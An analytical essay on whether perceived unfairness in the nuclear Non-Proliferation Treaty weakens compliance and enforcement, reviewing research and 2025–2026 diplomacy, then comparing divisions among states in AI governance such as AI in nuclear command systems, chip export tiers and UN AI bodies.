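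In 2026 Viet, the conference president, tried to keep the technical content and drop the politics. According to Elbahtimy, Viet's 21 May draft omitted a paragraph of "grave concern" about Ukraine's nuclear facilities but kept the five principles. The final draft dropped the principles too, "apparently due to Russian objections", according to Flatoff and Kimball. Sethi and Samudra (2026) write that the seven pillars also disappeared and that the conference failed to mention attacks on peaceful facilities. According to the United Nations summary, the final draft still contained general language on such attacks and on safety in war zones.

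The text on the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites changed in a similar way. Viet's first draft noted the "grave concerns" that states had expressed about the strikes. After the American delegation objected, the next draft instead urged all states not to attack peaceful nuclear facilities, without naming any country, according to the Arms Control Association. European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) records that Russia's representative had called the strikes a "direct attack on the NPT" at another UN meeting a month earlier. Most European states had only expressed regret about the strikes, although they wanted strong words on Ukraine. Russia and the United States each accepted a general rule against attacks but resisted any text about their own attacks.

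### Objections that equal rights would not remove

If every state had the same nuclear rights, American companies would still not want to rebuild old reactors, China and India would still dislike binding outside standards, and Cameroon would still need money for its regulator. Governments left out of a summit would still resent it. But Brazil would have less reason to suspect a safety clause, because enrichment rules would no longer come from states with a different status. The complaint that security rules ignore military stocks comes directly from a few states having those stocks.

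Attacks on nuclear sites are harder to classify. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr plant in the 1980s, when neither country had nuclear weapons, so abolishing those weapons would not make reactors safe in wartime. India and Pakistan, though rivals, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations and have exchanged lists of them every year since 1992. Each can retaliate against the other, which gives both a reason to keep the agreement. Ukraine and Iran are much less able to deter a nuclear-armed attacker.

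## Does perceived unfairness weaken the non-proliferation rules?

Non-aligned diplomats have warned for decades that the NPT cannot last if the nuclear-weapon states ignore their own obligations under it. The usual Western reply is that governments build bombs out of fear rather than resentment. The two sides are often talking about different kinds of behaviour.

The claim is causal. If the nuclear-weapon states disarm too little, or if powerful governments enforce the rules unevenly, other states will act differently from how they would otherwise have acted. They might:

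- comply less, by hiding material or breaking other duties they have already accepted
- help less, by refusing to tighten the rules or to enforce them against someone else
- seek nuclear weapons of their own.

A government may do one of these without the others. Egypt, for example, refuses new rules but has mostly complied with existing ones and has no known weapons programme.

Researchers can test only part of the grievance. The treaty has given five states different rights since 1968, so there is no equal version to compare it with, and researchers can learn very little about the effect of the unequal rights themselves. But the armed states' record on disarmament has varied over time, and enforcement has varied from case to case. The evidence is therefore about the effects of unkept promises and, to a lesser extent, double standards.

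### The argument for a link

The "linkage hypothesis" holds that disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states makes other states more supportive of non-proliferation. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf reviewed it in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) and concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase that support, but would not solve all the treaty's problems. *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a short summary from International Security, sets out his reasoning.

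One state's nuclear forces could encourage proliferation directly, by leading another state to seek the bomb. They could also do so indirectly, because governments that feel cheated may refuse to help enforce the rules, which makes it easier for some other state to get the bomb. Most critics of this view argue that disarmament is irrelevant because regional rivalries and other factors drive proliferation. Some fear that American disarmament would encourage proliferation, because allies might doubt American protection and build their own nuclear weapons.

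Knopf looks for links in states' security calculations, bargaining over the treaty, norms about nuclear weapons, domestic politics and leaders' psychology. He gives most weight to a combination of norms and psychology. Non-nuclear states face demands for new commitments, such as the Additional Protocol, while the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the treaty have not met their existing ones. People who feel unfairly treated can react strongly, and a government may then withhold cooperation even though it would be worse off if another state acquired nuclear weapons. Knopf also responds to the worry about allies, citing his research on security guarantees, which found that allies judge these guarantees more by their relationship with Washington and the extent of defence cooperation than by the number of American warheads.

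Knopf compares arguments and describes the size of the effect only as "modest". He reasons that some link probably exists because the arguments against one do not hold in every case. That inference needs examples, and his main one is India, whose leaders often cite China's weapons. But fear of a neighbour's bombs is a security motive. If China had disarmed, India might have stayed unarmed without thinking the treaty any fairer. The example supports a link between disarmament and proliferation, but is weak evidence that perceived unfairness matters. Knopf's point about withheld cooperation is more persuasive, though it is little help in predicting which states will seek weapons.

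### Does the size of the American arsenal matter?

If the linkage hypothesis is right, we might expect more proliferation and less cooperation when the United States has more warheads. Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested this with data on the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011. He compared it with several things that other states did:

- whether they explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons
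- whether they gave sensitive nuclear assistance to states without the bomb
- how they voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council.

After allowing for other security, economic and political factors, he found no evidence of a relationship with any of these. The result held when he measured the arsenal in other ways and when he looked at subsets of the data.

This result is a serious problem for the claim that cutting warheads will by itself discourage other states from seeking nuclear weapons. But the test has limits. All states face the same American arsenal in a given year, so 67 years of data contain at most 67 different arsenal sizes, and much else changed over those years. The test could also miss a small effect because few states have ever sought nuclear weapons.

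Knopf had argued before Kroenig's article appeared that warhead numbers are the wrong measure, because non-nuclear states pay more attention to signs that the five nuclear-weapon states intend to keep their weapons indefinitely. For example, a warhead count for the 1990s would include the thousands of warheads the United States retired, but not the Senate's rejection of the test-ban treaty in 1999.

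Kroenig's study also uses Security Council votes as an outcome, but the five nuclear-weapon states hold a third of the seats, so the votes are a poor guide to what the other 180 or so members of the NPT think. None of his outcomes measures whether a state accepts stricter inspection, which is where Knopf expects resentment to do the most damage. The study is therefore decent evidence that American warhead numbers don't drive other states to seek weapons, but weak evidence about their willingness to strengthen the rules.

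### The selection problem

If governments regarded the treaty as a sham, we would expect membership to make little difference to who seeks nuclear weapons. Members have sought them less often than non-members, but this comparison is misleading because governments choose whether to join, and those that don't want nuclear weapons may be more likely to do so.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* illustrates the difficulty with different kinds of hypothetical member states. One never wanted the bomb and lost nothing by joining. Another wanted it but joined under pressure, and then could not pursue it without inspectors noticing. A third has new leaders who want weapons and regret that their predecessors signed. All of them appear in the data only as members, and each has a reason to say that it never wanted the bomb.

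A little algebra makes the problem clearer. Let *N* be the share of non-members that seek nuclear weapons and *M* the share of members that do. Let *C* be the share of members that would have sought them if the treaty had not existed. Then

*N* − *M* = (*C* − *M*) + (*N* − *C*).

*C* − *M* is the treaty's effect on its members, and *N* − *C* is the difference between joiners and refusers that would have existed anyway. In an invented example, 80 of 100 states have no interest in the bomb and all of them join, while the other 20 stay out and 10 of those seek it. *N* is then 50 per cent and *M* is zero, so the treaty looks very effective. But *C* is also zero, so the treaty has had no effect on its members. Researchers can observe *N* and *M* but not *C*, so they cannot calculate the treaty's effect directly.

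Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu try to get round this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). According to CSIS, they first estimate how likely each state was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances. They then compare a member in a particular year with a non-member that looked very similar, using the non-members to stand in for *C*. In this matched sample, the estimated chance that a state pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. If these were constant yearly chances of starting a programme, about half of the non-members would start one within ten years, compared with about one member in nine.

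Matching can only account for what researchers can measure. Governments that want the bomb usually hide that desire, so two states may look alike but differ in how much they want it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Nobody knows exactly when some secret programmes began or ended, and there are so few cases that reclassifying one or two can change the results.

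Other studies are less clear-cut. In Fuhrmann and Lupu's survey of the field, six of thirteen studies associated the treaty with less proliferation, and the other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. The political scientist Nicholas Miller is therefore too confident when he writes in Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024), *Roundtable Review 15-35*, that one quantitative study after another has shown that the treaty limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own study still deserves more weight than the rest because it deals with selection better.

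If Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, an unequal treaty has restrained its members. This counts against the idea that states must think a treaty fair before it can affect them, though it does not show whether a fairer treaty would have restrained them more. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* lists two ways the treaty may work. Inspection gives governments information about each other and makes the consequences of cheating worse, and the treaty also affects domestic politics. A government that resents the nuclear-weapon states can still value information about what its neighbour is doing.

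### American pressure

*The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, uses archives and interviews with officials to study how states came to accept the rules. Its main cases are Japan, Indonesia and Egypt, which it follows through their decisions to join the NPT, the treaty's extension in 1995 and the campaign for the Additional Protocol. It also covers Cuba's decision to join and South Africa's role in the 1995 extension. Gibbons argues that states closely tied to the American-led order agree quickly after ordinary diplomacy, while less closely tied states need inducements or personal appeals from the White House. She argues that the United States uses coercion against adversaries, often without success.

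Gibbons reports in her reply to Craig and colleagues that she found little evidence that promises to disarm increased adherence to the non-proliferation rules. The 1995 negotiations over extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty illustrate her point. Indonesia wanted the United States to commit to a nuclear test ban, but American diplomats persuaded South Africa not to support the demand. The non-nuclear states then accepted the treaty's indefinite extension without a legally binding commitment in return.

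Her reviewers question how complete this picture is. Michal Onderco notes that she relies mainly on American documents and often lacks the perspective of the countries Washington was trying to persuade. This matters a lot here because American files may not record how much resentment diplomats had to overcome. Tom Sauer counts eleven decisions in the book and says the United States clearly succeeded in seven. He doubts her explanation of an eighth, Cuba's. The other three, Indonesia and Egypt in 1995 and Egypt again over the Additional Protocol, were failures. Both governments had asked for something in return, Indonesia on testing and Egypt on Israel.

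Miller thinks Gibbons understates coercion. For example, the United States and Canada implied to Japan that its nuclear supplies would be at risk if it did not ratify the NPT. Gibbons largely accepts this and says she might now distinguish public from private coercion.

If private pressure was common, it may have hidden the effect of unfairness. In the data, a resentful government that gives way to Washington looks the same as a contented one, even though the United States had to work harder to win it over. If so, resentment should matter more as American influence declines. Gibbons expects something similar and recommends that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states take disarmament more seriously. Miller asks why disarmament should matter in future if it did not matter before. The answer depends on whether earlier governments were indifferent to disarmament or cared about it but gave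 way to American pressure. Gibbons's cases cannot settle this, because that pressure was present throughout.

### Who helps to enforce the rules?

Punishing a violator also hurts the states that do it, since sanctions cut off their own trade. Kaplow (2015) studies when states are willing to accept such losses. He places states on a scale according to which non-proliferation agreements they have joined or stayed out of, using a technique that political scientists developed to place legislators by their votes. He finds that a state's record significantly affects how likely other governments are to accept losses to act against it if it seeks nuclear weapons. In his view, they use the record to judge whether pressure would work and how much harm the violation would do.

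If Kaplow is right, some apparent favouritism is a calculation about which violators will respond to pressure, though this is unlikely to satisfy a government under sanctions. His results concern the violator's record, so they do not show whether a sense of unfairness makes other states reluctant to help.

Votes on Iran at the IAEA are a rough test of whether perceived unfairness weakens enforcement. Support for action against Iran rose between November 2025 and September 2026. It should have fallen if stalled disarmament or the unpunished attacks on Iran strongly discouraged governments from helping to enforce the rules. The majority might have been larger without those grievances, but it was still comfortable.

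Some governments have also been reluctant to criticise a nuclear-armed state. At a 2025 preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, the non-aligned members declined to name Russia over its nuclear threats, according to The Loop's *The Global South in a changing nuclear order*. South Africa and Brazil abstained on parts of a resolution demanding that Russia return the Zaporizhzhia plant, saying that these went beyond the IAEA's functions. Resentment of nuclear privilege would make Russia an obvious target, so these governments were more likely influenced by their relations with Moscow and a wish to stay out of the war. Some may also have thought that Western governments were holding Russia to a standard they do not apply to themselves, which would fit the complaint about double standards.

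### Do voters react to unfairness?

Survey experiments could avoid the selection problem, because researchers randomly assign the messages people read. In the ideal experiment, researchers would tell people in non-nuclear states about an unkept promise or a double standard, then ask whether their government should accept inspections, support sanctions or build a bomb. The available surveys mostly cover other questions.

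In *Antinormative messaging group cues and nuclear ban treaty*, Herzog and Baron surveyed 1,219 Americans to see how criticism of the treaty banning nuclear weapons affects support for disarmament. Official messages, especially criticisms of the treaty on security and institutional grounds, increased opposition to it but had little effect on people's existing dislike of nuclear weapons. The experiment shows that a government can change opinion about a particular rule. But the respondents live in a nuclear-armed state and the messages argued against disarmament, so the experiment doesn't show how people elsewhere react to slow disarmament.

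Larger surveys suggest that people do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons. Lauren Sukin and colleagues surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Can nuclear deterrence and disarmament go hand in hand?*, they found that the public values both deterrence and disarmament. So someone who complains about the nuclear-armed states may also want the protection that nuclear weapons seem to offer.

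GlobeScan's *Global Attitudes toward Nuclear Weapons* found that across 27 non-nuclear countries, 36 per cent of people support their country developing nuclear weapons and 37 per cent oppose it. The 36 per cent is weak evidence of anger at an unequal treaty, because in many of these countries large numbers of respondents wrongly believed that their country already had nuclear weapons, or did not know whether it did. People who don't know that their country is unarmed are unlikely to resent the rule against it having nuclear weapons.

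### What else explains who seeks the bomb?

Scholars usually explain proliferation by threats, alliances, costs or domestic politics. Each explanation makes predictions that would be surprising if perceived unfairness were the main cause.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security threats | States with a dangerous rival seek the bomb whatever they think of the treaty; angry states without one do not | Pakistan started its programme in the 1970s, after losing a war to India |
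| Alliances | Interest grows when a protector seems unreliable, even in states that do well under the rules | South Koreans support a national arsenal |
| Cost | Governments stop when others catch them or threaten their supplies, although nobody has disarmed | Taiwan and South Korea gave way in the 1970s |
| Domestic politics | Policy changes with the government, although the treaty and the armed states stay the same | Argentina and Brazil opened their plants to each other after military rule ended |

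Security threats are the most common explanation for why states built nuclear weapons. But several states with dangerous neighbours, including West Germany and Japan, did not build them, and alliances help to explain why. A study by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, reported in Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), found support for the idea that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build a bomb. The European Leadership Network's *How opposing views on nuclear deterrence fracture the non-proliferation regime* describes how doubts about American protection are now feeding nuclear debates in Europe, Japan and South Korea. These allies have been among the most contented members of the NPT. If unfairness were the main cause of such debates, we would expect them in Indonesia or Mexico instead.

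Some states with the technical ability to build nuclear weapons choose not to because of the consequences they would face. A civilian reactor programme gives a country skills that are useful for a bomb, but Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that it also makes secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more painful, since the country has a power industry to lose. He attributes these restraints largely to deliberate policy, which suggests that the rules still deter states that dislike them.

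Domestic explanations attribute nuclear decisions to who governs and what they want. Etel Solingen, a political scientist, argues that leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons programmes because these would drive both away. This can account for changes that are hard to reconcile with the other explanations, such as Brazil's decision to join the NPT in 1998. Brazilian diplomats had called the treaty discriminatory for thirty years, and its text had not changed.

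These explanations account for non-compliance better than unfairness does. Most members that the IAEA has found in breach, from Iraq to Iran, had hostile relations with the United States, a neighbour or both. The timing of their breaches also did not match the nuclear-armed states' record on disarmament. Iran, for example, continued its hidden enrichment work through the 1990s, when Russia and the United States were dismantling large numbers of weapons.

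Unfairness does better at explaining why states refuse to help. The dispute over enrichment is the clearest example. Many countries with no plans to enrich uranium opposed limits on it, and threats, alliances and costs don't obviously explain why. Opposition to the IAEA's fuel bank largely faded once the plan left every state's rights intact, although the states' other interests were much the same as before. The example isn't conclusive, because some governments may only have wanted to keep the option of enriching later, but it is better evidence for the fairness argument than anything in the statistical studies.

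### Few nuclear-armed states and few new rules

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Scheinman (2021) points out that analysts in the 1960s had expected 20 to 25, but the total was the same as thirty years earlier, because South Africa had given up its nuclear weapons and North Korea had acquired them. Yet NPT members have not agreed on a substantive review document since 2010. Bandarra and Wunderlich (2026) write in *When the Cornerstone Cracks* that members increasingly take difficult issues to other forums.

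Sauer counts five or six nuclear-armed states before the treaty and four or five more since, and says that by this standard it has failed. Gibbons replies that more than 30 states have pursued nuclear weapons in some capacity and only nine have them. Her comparison is more useful because it covers what happened to states that showed an interest. Sauer's depends on the assumption that the number would have stayed the same without the treaty. But the selection problem affects Gibbons's comparison too, since some of her states may have had only a slight interest, and nobody can say how many of them the treaty stopped.

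Both the low number and the stalled rules make sense given what each requires. Each government decides for itself whether to stay unarmed, and most have good reasons to do so. SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* separates the treaty's strategic core, the restraint that limits the risk of nuclear war, from the promises on peaceful uses and disarmament that negotiators added to it. A state can be bitterly disappointed by the promises and still benefit from the core. The academics Joelien Pretorius and Sauer have urged non-nuclear states to leave the NPT to challenge the five, but no government has taken their advice.

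Strengthening the rules, by contrast, requires governments to agree to something new, often by consensus. Suppose that each of 191 members had a one per cent chance of blocking a document, independently of the others. The document would fail about 85 per cent of the time. If each of the 186 non-nuclear members had the same chance of starting a weapons programme, we would expect only about two programmes. Discontent can therefore stop a conference from reaching agreement even when it hardly affects the number of nuclear-armed states.

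Recent review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty broke down over regional disputes rather than discontent with unequal rules. Resentment of those rules probably did more to keep the Additional Protocol voluntary and to defeat new limits on enrichment, though commercial interests also played a part in both.

The history of earlier reforms is ambiguous too. Robichaud, in Asterisk, argues that governments tightened the rules after shocks, mainly India's first test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. The first reforms came in the mid-1970s, while the superpowers' arsenals were still growing, so disarmament was not a precondition. But the reforms of the 1990s, including the Additional Protocol, coincided with the deepest cuts ever made in nuclear arsenals. The discovery in Iraq may have persuaded governments that inspectors needed more access, and the cuts may have made it easier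 to agree on granting it. Two periods of reform are too few to separate these effects.

Researchers also disagree about whether the treaty is in trouble. *Is the NPT unraveling?*, by Miriam Barnum and James Lo, analyses the language of Review Conference statements. Onderco lists it among the works arguing that the treaty is not in crisis. BASIC, a British think tank, is more worried. It argues that the link between disarmament and non-proliferation is harder to sustain now that New START has ended and pressure falls mainly on Iran, North Korea and possible future proliferators such as South Korea and Saudi Arabia. *Lessons for nuclear proliferation from the myth of Orpheus* (Bandarra, 2026) suggests that states may keep praising the treaty while trusting it less.

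Damage of that kind might take years to affect the number of nuclear-armed states. The weakness of the early safeguards was also hard to see from that number, and became clear only with the discovery of Iraq's programme.

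## Where does AI governance divide states in a similar way?

The closest parallel to the nuclear divide is where AI affects nuclear weapons, because only the nine nuclear-armed states have nuclear command systems to protect. No treaty divides states into those that may build advanced AI and those that may not, and other disputes over AI divide states differently. The United States limits who can buy the best chips, some companies choose who can use their strongest models, and most governments had no part in the early talks about rules.

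### Human control over nuclear weapons

In October 2025 Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems (United Nations, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Nuclear powers once tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

A nuclear command system is the network through which a government detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its forces. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a graduate school and think tank in Singapore, explain how AI could make such a system less reliable. Developers have little data for training or testing a model for this work, so a model that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An adversary could secretly corrupt the training data. Officers short of time may also trust the model's advice too readily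 because it looks objective.

The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. The final version, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), does four things:

- It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by itself, and to inform other governments voluntarily about how they ensure this.
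- It asks disarmament bodies and treaty meetings to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session.

The resolution isn't binding, and it does not forbid the use of AI in early warning or any other part of a command system.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained. Most of the reasons below come from RSIS, but India's come from the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the committee debate.

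| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for command systems |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states |
| India | Abstained | Humans will decide on any use, but the subject needs more discussion and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology |
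| Pakistan | Abstained | The text covered too few risks and ignored differences in how armed states manage their systems |

None of these reasons supports letting machines decide on nuclear war. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep that decision under human control, and the resolution cites their statement along with a similar one by Britain and France. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from the Indian think tank ORF, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command system soon.

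The resolution's limited discussion of AI's benefits is a weak reason to vote against it, because the resolution would still let a government use AI under human supervision. The objection has some merit, since AI might sort warning data more accurately and so prevent a false alarm, and the preamble mentions only AI's possible uses in disarmament and risk reduction. Switzerland also told the committee that the text should have said more about how AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war, but it still voted yes.

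Fear of later obligations better explains the opposition. States have not agreed on a definition of "human control", and once the Assembly has demanded it, governments can ask each other for proof that they have it. RSIS and ORF both think the opponents wanted to avoid expectations or commitments that might restrict them later.

Russia's objection was about who should discuss the subject first. A delegate made much the same argument about the NPT in 1965. States without nuclear weapons have a good answer, because an accidental nuclear war would affect them too.

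Egypt's delegate praised Mexico for seeking common ground but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition in the process. He said the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". Non-nuclear members of the NPT also made concessions in May 2026 and got no agreed document, whereas in the General Assembly a majority could at least adopt the text.

#### The votes that do not fit

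States without nuclear weapons were divided on the resolution. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it, and 41 other unarmed states abstained. Together, these 44 states made up about 27 per cent of the 162 unarmed states that took part in the vote.

Alliances and alignment with Washington explain some of these votes, but not Burundi's. Japan, which depends on American protection, abstained and said the text needed a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Bjertén and Varella (2025) report in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that some other allies of nuclear-armed states also abstained or voted no. Argentina has no American nuclear guarantee, but its government often votes with Washington. On the same day, Argentina, Israel and the United States cast the only votes against a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free Middle East.

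### Military AI in general

The nine nuclear-armed states did not stand apart from other states on two broader resolutions that the Assembly adopted the same day, according to the United Nations' account of the votes. This suggests that possessing nuclear weapons does not determine how states vote on military AI.

| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | Nuclear-armed states against | Nuclear-armed states abstaining |
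|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea | China, India, Pakistan |
| AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | None |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | China |

Britain, France, India and Pakistan neither opposed the two broader texts nor abstained on them. Britain and France, at least, seem to have objected to a demand about their nuclear forces rather than to discussing military AI at the UN.

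The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US explanation that the second resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had nuclear weapons and leading AI companies in both years, so the change of president explains the reversal better than either.

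The resolution that the United States opposed authorised informal talks in Geneva. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, the talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first UN gathering of their kind on military AI. In November 2026 the Russian newspaper Vzglyad reported that UN discussion of how to regulate AI-based weapons would wait until 2028, and that Russia saw no reason for further limits on military AI.

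Governments have also tried to agree outside the UN, at a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The third was held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its non-binding text affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encouraged testing, risk assessment and clear chains of command. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the text of the previous summit, held in Seoul in 2024.

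Fifty countries at A Coruña did not endorse the text, and at most a handful of them have nuclear weapons, so nuclear-armed states protecting themselves can't be the only reason for the low support. Some governments may have declined because the two leading AI powers did. A country gains little security from promising restraint when the strongest militaries have not promised the same.

### Three tiers of chip buyers

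The nearest AI equivalent to the NPT's classes of states was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export regulation that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. Companies need tens of thousands of specialised chips to train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. American firms design most of these chips and a Taiwanese firm makes them. The rule used this dependence to sort countries into three tiers.

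| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national quota |
| Second | Most of the world, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or twice that under an agreement with Washington |
| Third | Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Almost none |

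In the second tier, small orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count against the quota, and companies that met American security requirements could buy many more. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. (Weights are the numerical values that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run a copy.)

The tiers did not follow nuclear status, since India and Israel were in the second tier and Japan and South Korea were in the first. They also did not closely follow alliances. Only ten of the 27 EU members were in the first tier, and Poland and Portugal, both in NATO, were in the second. The European Commission promptly complained that the United States had restricted some EU members.

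Governments had less say in the AI tiers than in the NPT's classes. States without nuclear weapons negotiated over the treaty, signed it and got Articles IV and VI in return, while the American government wrote the chip rule alone. But the AI tiers were less fixed than the NPT's classes. A government could double its quota by making an agreement, and a company could qualify for more chips by improving its security, whereas Brazil cannot become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

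The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". If that explanation is sincere, resentment of unequal treatment helped to end the rule within four months, though it has never ended the NPT. But American chipmakers, which stood to lose sales, had also lobbied hard against the rule.

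#### What controls chip exports now

The repeal left in place licensing rules from October 2022 and October 2023. These require American permission to send the most advanced chips to China, Russia and several dozen other countries, including the Gulf states. Most countries outside that list can buy without a quota, so countries such as Poland and Brazil clearly gained from the repeal.

For countries that still need licences, much depends on what they can offer Washington. In November 2025 the United States authorised companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. Both countries had promised large investments in America. A poorer country on the licensing list, such as Mongolia, has much less to bargain with. As with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India, a country's value to the exporters can matter as much as its conduct.

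American policy towards China has also changed. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy the following month. Allowing sales in return for a share of the proceeds weakens the security argument for denying chips to others, because the payment does not make China less of a military rival. A defender can say that the United States still withholds its best chips and keeps Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers. That strategy is coherent, but it aims to preserve an American lead, so other governments have little reason to regard it as a neutral safety rule.

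### Models for selected users

Some AI companies now also restrict their most capable models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026 before opening it to paying customers. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would be able to use its full cyber capabilities. This caution is reasonable because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as the people who run the software and need to repair it.

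When a company limits an AI model that finds software weaknesses to users it chooses, it creates a new kind of inequality, because foreign governments have no right to access. Hospitals and power companies in an excluded country run much the same software as those elsewhere, so they face the same attacks with less chance to prepare. Article IV of the NPT gives unarmed states a legal claim to peaceful nuclear technology, but no agreement gives governments a similar claim to AI models. Governments could ask for one without asking for unrestricted release. It might include published criteria for choosing users, or early warnings about weaknesses that the model has found.

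### Who takes part in writing the rules?

In September 2024 an advisory body appointed by the UN secretary-general published *Governing AI for Humanity*. It compared participation in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, among them the principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Seven countries had taken part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none. (That 118 states also voted for resolution 80/23 is a coincidence.)

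The choice of initiatives exaggerates the contrast somewhat. One of the seven initiatives was a G7 statement, so only the G7's members, the same seven countries, could have taken part in all of them. The comparison also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all UNESCO members adopted. But the figure of 118 would be the same without the G7 statement, because those countries took part in none of the other six initiatives either.

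The General Assembly responded in 2025 by creating a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The panel assesses existing research, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. Its 40 members serve three-year terms. UN bodies chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to AP. Two members are American and two are Chinese.

The United States asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting no. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia, China and many developing countries. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine only because it objected to a Russian member.

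The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach" by the UN. She said her government would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she criticised how the UN had chosen the members. That concern about influence is a reason to examine the panel's membership and methods, but it does not explain why the United States was almost alone in opposing the panel, because other democracies, including Japan and France, had the same reason to worry and voted yes.

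The first dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). All UN members may take part, and the panel presents its assessment at each session, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains. The 118 excluded countries therefore now have a forum they can attend by right, which the organisers of the nuclear security summits denied to most states. This removes one source of resentment. But the dialogue only discusses and the panel only assesses research. Neither can oblige a company or a government to do anything, so a country can attend every session without gaining any influence over who gets chips or models.

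### The Russian draft of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft supports the new panel and dialogue, affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI and calls for developing countries to have more access to the technology. It also warns against letting a handful of companies and states monopolise AI, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti, and it expressly excludes military uses.

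Sources agree that 79 states voted for the Russian draft and 57 against, but they differ on abstentions. Vedomosti and other Russian outlets report 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47, citing the UN's press release. The UN figure is better, and it implies that 183 states took part, the same number that voted on a draft about sand and dust storms at the same meeting. By either count, fewer than half of the participating states supported the Russian draft, so Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, overstated the result when he said that most delegations did not believe the opponents' arguments.

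| Vote | States and groups |
|---|---|
| For | Russia, Belarus, North Korea, China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Mexico, Qatar |
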